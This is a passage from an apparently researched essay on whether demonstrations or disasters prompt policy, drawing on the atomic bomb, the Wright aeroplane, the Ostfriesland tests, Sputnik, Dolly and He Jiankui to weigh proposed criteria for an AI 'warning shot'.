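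Of the five conditions, favourable politics fits the results best, but this may be partly circular, because the main evidence that governments were ready to cooperate in 1986 is that they did. A fair test would require rating the politics of many events before knowing what followed. Six famous cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The ozone treaties, which the same writers discuss, are evidence that having institutions and solutions ready helps.

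A clear cause may be the hardest condition for an AI incident to meet. Scientists could trace fallout to one Soviet reactor, but if an AI system disrupted a financial market, people could blame the model, the company that deployed it, or someone who misused it.

The list also covers only international agreements, so Three Mile Island counts as a failure, although the domestic reforms that followed it probably did more for reactor safety than the two Chernobyl conventions. Similar domestic reforms could matter a great deal for AI, because only a few countries have frontier developers.

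### Eight criteria for an AI warning shot

In 2026, AI governance researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed more demanding criteria for a warning shot about superintelligence. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against the danger of extinction.

| Criterion | Requirement | Historical support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | The event is plausible | True by definition |
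| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | True by definition |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Good for attention, weaker for policy |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Some |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Mixed |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Some |
| Backlash | It makes people hostile to further AI development | Mostly conjecture |
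| Response availability | A legitimate policy and well-placed supporters are ready | Strong |

The researchers cite two cyberattacks to support the visceral criterion. An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security community remembers it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The second attack may have drawn more attention partly because it happened in the United States, where the people who write most about AI policy live.

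Someone has to expect an event for a response to be ready when it happens, but the event can't change the minds of people who fully expected it. The most useful event may therefore be one that specialists predicted and everyone else did not, as happened with Katrina and California's levees.

The claim that preparation requires a backlash has the least support. Governments didn't have to turn against nuclear power to agree to the Chernobyl conventions, and the IAEA, which exists partly to promote nuclear power, organised the negotiations. People can want safeguards for a technology they intend to keep using. Backlash may be necessary for the halt these researchers want, but not for preparation in general.

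The researchers are more convincing when they explain why a backlash might not occur. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI had helped, since they still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Even with proof, governments might respond by using more AI to detect and treat diseases. A cyberattack could increase spending on AI for cyber defence, and a spectacular military success would make other armies want the same system. The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. This conclusion supports the policy they already favoured, but their argument doesn't depend on that policy.

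Another objection is that disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for the first flood or meltdown before preparing, because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including politicians, so they could prepare for it in advance, as governments do at great expense for a possible war with a rival power. That seems right about their incentives, but politicians would act on those incentives only if they already believed the danger was real. Many people want a warning shot because they think politicians don't believe it.

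## The atomic bomb before and after it was shown

The United States spent well over a billion dollars on the atomic bomb before anyone had seen one explode. The government acted on the calculations of a few physicists, so the bomb is probably the strongest counterexample to the claim that people prepare only for what they have seen. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 then dramatically demonstrated its power, so we can compare what governments did before and after.

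### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter of a century of work on splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal Nature, he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". Within two days a stronger version of the remark had reached New Zealand, where the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. No experiment had proved this, and Rutherford was giving an opinion about the methods physicists had at the time, which used up far more energy than they released.

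Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke. Szilard realised that if an atom of some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, and so on in a nuclear chain reaction. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

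Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he had some idea of where a nuclear chain reaction might lead. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (MIRI, 2015) credits him with correctly predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But he didn't know which element would work. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and he couldn't raise the £2,000 he wanted to test all the elements.

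In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, and his experiment led other physicists to the idea of a neutron chain reaction before any bomb existed. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that only Szilard and one Soviet physicist had thought of such a reaction in the previous six years. After the news of fission, three more physicists thought of it independently within about a week.

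### A pound of uranium

Fission still seemed an impractical way to make a bomb. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going in a solid block. Some physicists tried slowing the neutrons down with water, but a reaction that depends on slow neutrons is too slow for a bomb, because the uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split.

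Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, had published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but had not put any numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, his fellow refugee Otto Frisch asked him around February 1940 what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily.

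Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, worked out the answer in a few steps. Neutrons appear throughout a sphere of uranium but escape only through its surface, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. At the critical radius, births and losses balance. They found that this radius is 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, which they estimated at 2.6 centimetres. Taking the density of uranium as 15 grams per cubic centimetre gives:

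critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

critical mass = 4/3 × π × (2.1 cm)³ × 15 g/cm³ ≈ 600 g

They also calculated that with fast neutrons, the number of neutrons would multiply by e, about 2.7, every four billionths of a second. At that rate, one neutron would become about 70 billion in a ten-millionth of a second. With slow neutrons, the same growth would take at least 25,000 times as long, which is why only the fast reaction could make a powerful bomb.

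Because the critical mass was small, the question changed from whether anyone could build a bomb to how soon someone could separate enough uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day, enough for a critical mass in six days and a one-kilogram bomb in ten.

These numbers were badly wrong. The physics history *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that the estimate of the critical mass was far too low, although the analysis was fundamentally sound. The estimate was very sensitive to its inputs because mass depends on the cube of the radius, so if neutrons travel twice as far between collisions, the critical mass is eight times as large. Ord reports that the American uranium bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. The imagined plant would have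 taken almost two years to produce that much, and its separation method could not make weapons-grade uranium by itself.

Both errors made the bomb look easier to build. With better numbers, Frisch and Peierls might have concluded that it was a project for after the war. So it was partly luck that their calculation had the effect of a demonstration. To their credit, they wrote that the critical size was the one real uncertainty, and they asked only for a modest experiment to settle it, separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it.

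### What they foresaw

The second part of Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, written for readers who were not physicists, proved more accurate than the numbers. They expected one bomb to destroy the centre of a big city and spread radioactive material that could kill people several miles downwind. They thought the bomb probably could not be used without killing many civilians, and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

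Frisch and Peierls saw no effective defence, since no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of using another, which is the idea of nuclear deterrence, five years before the first bomb was built. They also recommended teams with radiation meters to warn people away from contaminated areas, because a person can receive a fatal dose and feel nothing for hours.

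They also gave the clearest argument against waiting for a demonstration. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so once Germany was known to have a bomb it would "obviously be too late" to start making one. They admitted they had no evidence of a German project, but all the relevant theory was public, and they thought that was enough reason to hurry.

### Two warnings, two governments

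Szilard had already tried to warn the American government in August 1939, when he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about uranium bombs. It suggested that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to travel by ship. Roosevelt was supportive, but the work went to a committee that Ord describes as badly run and short of resources.

Britain moved faster, setting up the MAUD Committee of scientists to investigate. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* notes that every history of the period acknowledges the memorandum's part in this. The committee's report went to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, filed it without showing it to his scientists. In 1941 Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British side, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results,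 and together they pressed the case in Washington.

By Ord's figures, US spending on the bomb rose from about $15 million in the three years before the country fully committed to it to $1.8 billion in the three years after. Roosevelt authorised what became the Manhattan Project in December 1941, a year before anyone produced a chain reaction.

The number was not enough by itself to prompt action. The committee that had neglected the general warning neglected the number too, and it sat in Briggs's files until Oliphant arrived. He did roughly what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, and without him the American programme would quite possibly have started too late to produce a bomb during the war.

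The physicists' calculations were enough to get the bomb built but had much less effect on plans to control it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before an arms race began. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk.

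### The proposal to show the bomb first

In June 1945, with Germany defeated and the first test five weeks away, a group of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to give it up under international supervision. The report argued that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would make such an offer hard to believe.

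Franck and colleagues thought that even a demonstration would be risky. Without an agreement, they warned, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. If international control looked unlikely, they argued, the United States should avoid even a harmless demonstration, so that its rivals would have to work without knowing that a bomb was possible. They allowed an exception if the government could not get public support for further research without showing the bomb, because delay might then do more harm than good.

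Franck's group took a more careful view of demonstrations than Sutskever does. They thought the same explosion could lead to an agreement or an arms race, depending on whether a workable offer came with it.

Even these scientists underestimated the bomb. They thought that in ten years a bomb might be as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. The one that exploded in New Mexico the following month was already about that powerful.

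Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked four senior physicists for their opinion. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They felt an obligation to save American lives, and sided with colleagues who thought military use would improve the chances of peace. But they recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon first, and said they had no special competence in politics.

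On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, agreed that there should be no demonstration. The committee decided that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, as summarised by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the physicists nor the committee seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals for international control.

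The two sides were considering demonstrations with different audiences and purposes. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prevent a later arms race. The physicists who advised Stimson changed the audience to the Japanese government and the purpose to ending the war.

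Von Hippel and Yoshida also considered how the bomb might have been demonstrated to Japan. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, some of them might have been blinded, and nothing would have remained to inspect the next day. A bomb on a mountain forest near Tokyo would have left a circle of burned and fallen trees three kilometres across. They thought the forest demonstration might possibly have done as much to end the war as the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

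Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists, had another reason for using the bomb. In a covering note quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he wrote that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next. This was Sutskever's argument for showing people the technology, except that Compton wanted to show it by using it in war.

Even in Japan, seeing the bomb did not settle what it was or how to respond. Army leaders received accurate army reports of the damage at Hiroshima but reportedly told the cabinet that a conventional bomb could have caused it. The military told the public that a white cloth would protect them from the flash. Many historians, as well as von Hippel and Yoshida, think the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did more than the bomb to bring about Japan's surrender.

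### From Hiroshima to the Baruch Plan

In the United States, officials took up the question of how to control atomic energy almost immediately after the bomb was used. Bohr's idea had led to nothing in 1944, but by December 1945 the State Department had an official plan for international control and had presented it in Moscow. The following August, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of the American programme after a long fight over how much power the military should have.

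The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. The report argued that inspections would never be enough, because a country could divert material from a power plant to a bomb. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

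Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had changed the plan to include swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw, having given up very little.

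Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty coming into force, at a time when only the United States had any. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection.

Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would probably have failed without them. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a fatal risk. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had too few soldiers to defend Europe without it.

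Meanwhile, both countries kept working on the bomb. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet programme, which had only about 20 scientists in 1943, sped up after Hiroshima. The United States accidentally helped it by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the American project had worked, on 12 August 1945. The government published the report partly to justify the project's cost, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

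The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This surprised most American planners, although two of Roosevelt's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb. He had seen the bomb and knew more than almost anyone about how to make one, but he still underestimated the Soviet Union's ability to do it.

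### Restraint or competition

Seeing the bomb led to both radical plans to restrain it and an arms competition. The plans became official policy within a few months but failed in little more than a year, while the competition lasted for decades.

It is hard to say how much the demonstration contributed to support for international control or to the urgency of the Soviet bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the support partly to the terrible war that had just ended and to the founding of the United Nations, which made other bold proposals seem possible. Soviet spies had been supplying information since before Hiroshima, so Stalin already knew that America was building a bomb. The attack made the Soviet project more urgent and removed any doubt that it could succeed.

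Franck's proposal might not have changed much. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a peaceful demonstration would have overcome Stalin's paranoia or created as strong a taboo against using nuclear weapons as the destruction of two cities did. If they are right, the horror of Hiroshima did produce a lasting restraint on using the bomb, though not on building it.

### How far AI is like the bomb

The people who imagined the bomb early had three unusual advantages, and AI shares each of them only in part.

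Peierls's formula let physicists calculate the threshold for an explosion from quantities they could measure. AI researchers can extrapolate time horizons and test scores, but they have no formula for how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Steinhardt used uranium to illustrate how more of the same ingredient can produce new behaviour, but in that case physicists could estimate in advance how much more was needed. Zaidi and Dafoe thought it may be easier to understand how a nuclear weapon could be dangerous than how an AI accident could, since the AI risks are subtler and can sound far-fetched.

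Very few people had to be convinced to build the atomic bomb, because Roosevelt could commit the country in secret. Private companies do most AI development, much of the knowledge is public, and Zaidi and Dafoe judged the barriers to entry to be lower than for nuclear weapons. AI is somewhat closer to the nuclear case in that there are few frontier developers, but persuading one government would still leave many others free to continue.

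The third advantage was a wartime enemy. Franck and colleagues recalled that fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pushed for their own. The fear was mistaken, because Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale programme. In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would avoid the same arms-race dynamic because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI is not in itself a weapon. But companies and countries can race without a war, and they can also be wrong about how close their rivals are.

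Another difference is that Britain and the United States could build a bomb without their enemy's consent, and each expected to be safer for having it. International control required them to trust a rival and give something up. The calculations of 1940 were enough to lead them to build a bomb, but even Hiroshima did not bring about international control. A country can make some preparations for AI alone and for its own safety, such as spending on defences against cyberattacks. Shared limits on training resemble international control, so the Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a good forecast would bring them about.

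People who have drawn lessons for AI from the failure of 1946 mostly suggest asking for less. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that agreements should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single international monopoly. Both are reasonable readings of one case, but Zaidi and Dafoe caution that a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend learning more from how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions than from their failure.

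## Technologies accepted only after a demonstration

The United States government refused to negotiate over an aeroplane that already flew, but a generation later it paid for an atomic bomb based on a calculation. It is only partly accurate to remember the aeroplane, the bomber, the satellite and the cloned or edited embryo as technologies that people did not take seriously until someone demonstrated them. In each case, some people had acted, or had good reason to act, before the famous event.

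### The aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, the astronomer whom Clarke accused of a failure of nerve, based his doubts about flight on a rule of geometry. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he compared two flying machines, identical except that one was twice as long, wide and thick. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing carries twice the weight. He concluded that small machines had the advantage, and that the first successful one would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

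The geometry is correct, but it applies only to scaled copies of one design. Alexander Graham Bell pointed this out, and Newcomb agreed in an essay that he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Newcomb still thought that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he considered this as certain as any physical fact. Today in Science History dates the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights.

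Newcomb also imagined a pilot flying at several hundred feet per second on a wing of 100 square feet, who would fall when he tried to stop. But lift grows with wing area as well as with speed, so a machine with bigger wings can fly more slowly. The aeroplane that the Wrights sold to the Army in 1909 needed no new metal or new force. It had 415 square feet of wing, made of wood and cotton, and carried two men at about 62 feet per second.

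By 1905 the Wrights had told the Army about their results, so it did not have to rely on arguments like Newcomb's. In a letter to their congressman that January, Wright and Wright (1905) reported 105 flights during the previous year. They offered either to supply machines that met agreed specifications or to sell their knowledge and a licence to their patents. The congressman passed the letter to the War Department, whose Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it could not pay for experiments and that the machine was evidently not yet practical. Wilbur called this a "flat turndown" in a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute (Wright, 1905, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

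The brothers tried again in October, in correspondence printed in Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*. This time they said the Army need not accept the machine until it had flown at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour. The board repeated its paragraph about experiments and asked for drawings. When the Wrights asked what a machine would have to do in a trial, the board answered that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until someone had shown it a machine that could fly level with an operator aboard.

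The Wrights did not want to show anyone their machine before they had a contract, because they feared that rivals would copy it. Their patent was not granted until May 1906, and they stopped flying publicly in late 1905 for nearly three years. Talks with the British War Office also stalled over a demonstration. The War Office asked for its military attaché to see a flight, but the Wrights offered him witnesses to earlier flights instead. In December 1906 the War Office decided not to buy.

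Buyers who insist on seeing a demonstration first can therefore wait a long time if the inventor won't give one without a commitment. The Wrights had offered a sensible solution, a contract under which the Army would pay nothing if the machine failed. The board's refusal even to name its conditions is hard to defend.

But the board had some reason to be wary. *Kept Alive by the Postman* (Miller, 2002), a history of the Army's first years of flying, describes how Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned, steam-powered model in May 1896. The flight helped persuade the board to put $50,000 into a full-sized version, which crashed twice in late 1903. Newspapers mocked Langley, congressmen accused the War Department of wasting public money, and inventors and cranks wrote in asking for money too. The officers had believed one demonstration too readily, and the failure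 that followed put them off a different machine that worked.

In January 1907, Fuller still told another correspondent that the board would not change its policy on flying machines (*Letter from Samson W. Fuller to John H. Lorimer*, Fuller, 1907). That spring, the Wrights planned to fly unannounced over a naval review in Virginia, which President Theodore Roosevelt would attend, and then fly away. They expected officers to face embarrassing questions afterward. They gave up the plan after an accident damaged their test craft and a dam broke on the river where they were practising.

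Army officials changed their minds about the Wright brothers' aeroplane before any Army officer had seen it fly. Members of the Aero Club of America interested President Roosevelt in the Wrights, his office sent a note to the Secretary of War, and an Army board wrote to the brothers in May 1907. Wilbur appeared before the board in December. The Army then published a specification for a flying machine and signed a contract with the Wrights in February 1908. Its officers had seen press reports, club bulletins and the note from the White House, and they knew that Alberto Santos-Dumont had made a short public flight in France in 1906.

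The public demonstrations came six months after the contract. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans before a French crowd, many of whom thought he was bluffing. The Spectator (1908) reported a week later that the French had generally disbelieved the stories from America and now admitted enthusiastically that he was ahead of everyone. In September Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer, near Washington. On the 17th a propeller cracked and the machine crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

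The Army postponed the trials for nine months. In July 1909, Orville Wright flew with a passenger for more than an hour while President Taft watched, and then averaged 42.6 miles an hour over a ten-mile course (Bradsher, 2019, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*). The Army took possession of the aeroplane on 2 August and paid $30,000.

The demonstration did much less to change what the Army thought aeroplanes were for. Congress set aside no money for military aviation until March 1911, when it voted $125,000, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Army Buys New Airplanes*. A U.S. Air Force documentary history records that by August 1914 the Army had obtained 30 aeroplanes and had lost or condemned 21 of them. At hearings in 1913, the Assistant Secretary of War told Congress that 99% of aviation's value in the immediate future would come from gathering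 and sending information. He did not expect air power to develop greatly within 15 or 20 years. Captain Paul Beck, a pilot, disagreed, describing tests in which airmen had dropped weights of up to 36 pounds within 20 feet of a target from 1,500 feet up. He complained that the country had done nothing in five years.

Newcomb made a similar concession. By September 1908 he was attacking the idea that flight would soon matter to commerce, as The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported. He had already made the same point about cheap rail travel in 1901, so he was not simply switching to a new objection, and it proved much more accurate than his point about insects. A flight around a field could show that flying was possible, but it gave very little evidence of what flying would cost or what an army could do with it.

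### Bombers against battleships

Another witness in 1913 was William "Billy" Mitchell, a signal officer who had not yet learned to fly. By 1921 he was a brigadier general, had commanded American air units in France, and was publicly arguing that aircraft had made the battleship obsolete. Most admirals disagreed. In 1920 the Navy had tested the effect of bombs on an old battleship, the *Indiana*, mostly by setting off charges placed on board. It had concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship. Published photographs of the wrecked *Indiana* cast doubt on this conclusion, and Congress pressed for a joint test with the Army.

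The main target was the *Ostfriesland*, a German battleship the United States received after the war. The Navy anchored it off the coast of Virginia, and officials, reporters and foreign officers watched from a ship nearby. On 20 July 1921 aircraft attacked with fairly small bombs, and the *Ostfriesland* stayed afloat. The next day Mitchell's crews dropped 2,000-pound bombs, several of which exploded in the water close to the hull. The battleship sank in less than half an hour.

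The Navy objected that the test was unrepresentative. The *Ostfriesland* was not moving, and it had no guns firing back and no crew to pump out water or close off flooded compartments. Mitchell's crews had also dropped their heavy bombs in quick succession, although the Navy had wanted pauses to inspect the damage. A joint board of Army and Navy officers accepted that aircraft with large enough bombs could sink any ship, but concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet.

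Mitchell had shown that a bomb could break a battleship's hull, but not that an aeroplane could hit a battleship that was steaming at full speed and shooting. The Navy's objection was a sound criticism of the test, but a poor reason to go on trusting battleships. Events in the Second World War supported both sides. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships, the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, which were moving and defended. But at Midway six months later, Army bombers attacking from high altitude, roughly as Mitchell had proposed, hit none of the Japanese carriers, while Navy dive bombers fatally damaged all four.

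The Navy was already investing in aviation before Mitchell's demonstration, so he deserves at most part of the credit for what it did next. Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics on 12 July 1921, nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank. The Navy was also already converting a coal ship into its first aircraft carrier, the *Langley*, which entered service in March 1922. Two much larger carriers followed in 1927, built on the hulls of battlecruisers that the United States had agreed in a naval treaty not to complete. Mitchell's publicity probably helped the Navy's own airmen get money, partly because admirals feared that he would otherwise take their aircraft for the separate air force he wanted. The Army court-martialled him in 1925 for publicly accusing his superiors of incompetence, and the United States did not create an independent air force until 1947.

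### Sputnik

The first satellite surprised American officials less than it surprised the public. In 1946, engineers at Project RAND, which advised the Army's air force, predicted that launching a satellite would affect the world about as much as the atomic bomb had. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, and the Soviet Union soon announced a similar plan. In early 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could launch one that year.

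On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, a metal ball 58 centimetres across that sent out a simple radio signal. Radio amateurs around the world could pick up the signal, and people went outside at dusk to look for the rocket stage trailing behind the satellite. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite had not increased his worries about national security at all. Over the next two months, the Soviets launched a second satellite with a dog inside, and the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in front of the press.

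The policies came quickly:

| Date | Response | Time after Sputnik |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1958 | The Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage advanced military research | 4 months |
| July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency | 10 months |
| September 1958 | The National Defense Education Act funds student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages | 11 months |

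Experts could tell from Sputnik that the Soviet rocket was very powerful, because the satellite weighed 84 kilograms, more than eight times as much as the one the Americans were planning. But the Soviet Union had already announced in August that it had tested an intercontinental missile. That announcement was more direct evidence that a Soviet warhead might soon be able to reach Americans, yet it caused far less alarm. Americans could only read about the missile test in newspapers, while anyone with the right radio could check Sputnik for themselves. The difference in public reaction is fairly good evidence that visibility did more than information to produce the policies.

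Sputnik's visibility was only one reason the US government responded as it did. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, opened hearings in November and kept the subject in the news. Supporters of federal money for education, who had been losing in Congress for years, now described their proposals as national defence. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, and it helps explain why the launch of a satellite led to laws about student loans.

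Eisenhower refused to accept that the country was in mortal danger, and he turned down a proposal for a huge fallout shelter programme. He was largely right. Politicians spent the next three years warning of a "missile gap", but by late 1961 American spy satellites had found that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Sputnik had given people an accurate idea of Soviet rocketry but led them to overestimate Soviet strength. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that people now use "Sputnik moment" for an event that makes a country feel it must act, especially when a competitor has an ability that it lacks. As the supposed missile gap shows, a country can feel this way even when it is ahead.

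### A cloned sheep and edited babies

Many biologists doubted that anyone could clone a mammal from an adult's cell. In 1984 the embryologists James McGrath and Davor Solter, who had tried a simpler version with mice, concluded that cloning mammals by transferring a nucleus was biologically impossible. In 1996 the Roslin Institute in Scotland reported that it had cloned two lambs, Megan and Morag, from cells grown from an embryo. Hardly anyone outside biology noticed, although the work on these lambs was most of the scientific breakthrough.

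In February 1997 the Roslin Institute announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Nobody had cloned a person or said they were about to, but newspapers and governments immediately turned their attention to human cloning. President Clinton barred federal money for it on 4 March, within two weeks of the announcement. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a protocol to ban it.

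Dolly, a cloned sheep, prompted people to regulate human cloning while it was still only imagined. The response was uneven. Congress never passed a general ban, because its members could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for research. Dolly may also have affected attitudes toward genetically modified crops. AI Impacts lists her among the events behind Europe's growing opposition to them in the late 1990s, but rates her relevance to crops as low. Mad cow disease was in the news at the same time, so her share of the effect is very uncertain.

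British lawmakers foresaw the danger of human cloning and tried to ban it before Dolly, but they were too specific about the technique. A 1990 law forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, which was how they expected cloning to work. The Dolly method instead puts a nucleus into an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 a court ruled that the law did not cover embryos made this way, and less than three weeks later Parliament banned placing them in a woman. Higher courts then decided that the 1990 law had covered them after all.

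Gene editing was different because by 2018 few experts doubted that someone could edit a human embryo's genes. Chinese scientists had done so in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. Scientists at an international meeting that year agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. China's health ministry had banned fertility clinics from manipulating embryos' genes since 2003.

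In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. He presented the work to an audience of specialists in Hong Kong, most of whom were appalled. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had stopped him.

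The 2003 rules failed because they were ministry regulations without serious criminal penalties, and because nobody was checking that they were followed. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethical approval. The day after his talk, the government ordered him to stop work. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

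Experts learned very little from He Jiankui's experiment about what gene editing could do, but they learned that a qualified scientist would ignore a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted. Governments then added penalties to a rule they already had, which was useful but too late for the children. They did not adopt the international moratorium that some leading scientists called for in 2019, under which each country would have voluntarily promised not to approve pregnancies with edited embryos while keeping the right to make its own decisions.

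### Delay, direction and durability

| Event | Delay | Direction | What lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright flights, 1908–09 | The Army signed six months before them; real money took until 1911 | Faster development | Military aviation, at first only for scouting |
| *Ostfriesland*, 1921 | Main reforms already under way | Faster development | Naval aviation; battleships kept their status for 20 years |
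| Sputnik, 1957 | 4 to 11 months | Faster development | ARPA and NASA, both still operating under similar names |
| Dolly, 1997 | Two weeks for funding; a year for the European protocol | Restraint | Bans in many countries, with gaps |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | A day for the order to stop; over two years for the criminal law | Restraint | Criminal penalties in China |

The quickest responses were orders that a president or ministry could give alone and that took little away from anyone powerful. The American order against human cloning, for example, disrupted little because no American agency was about to clone a person. Laws that needed a budget or a vote took months or years, and they passed sooner when someone had already drafted them.

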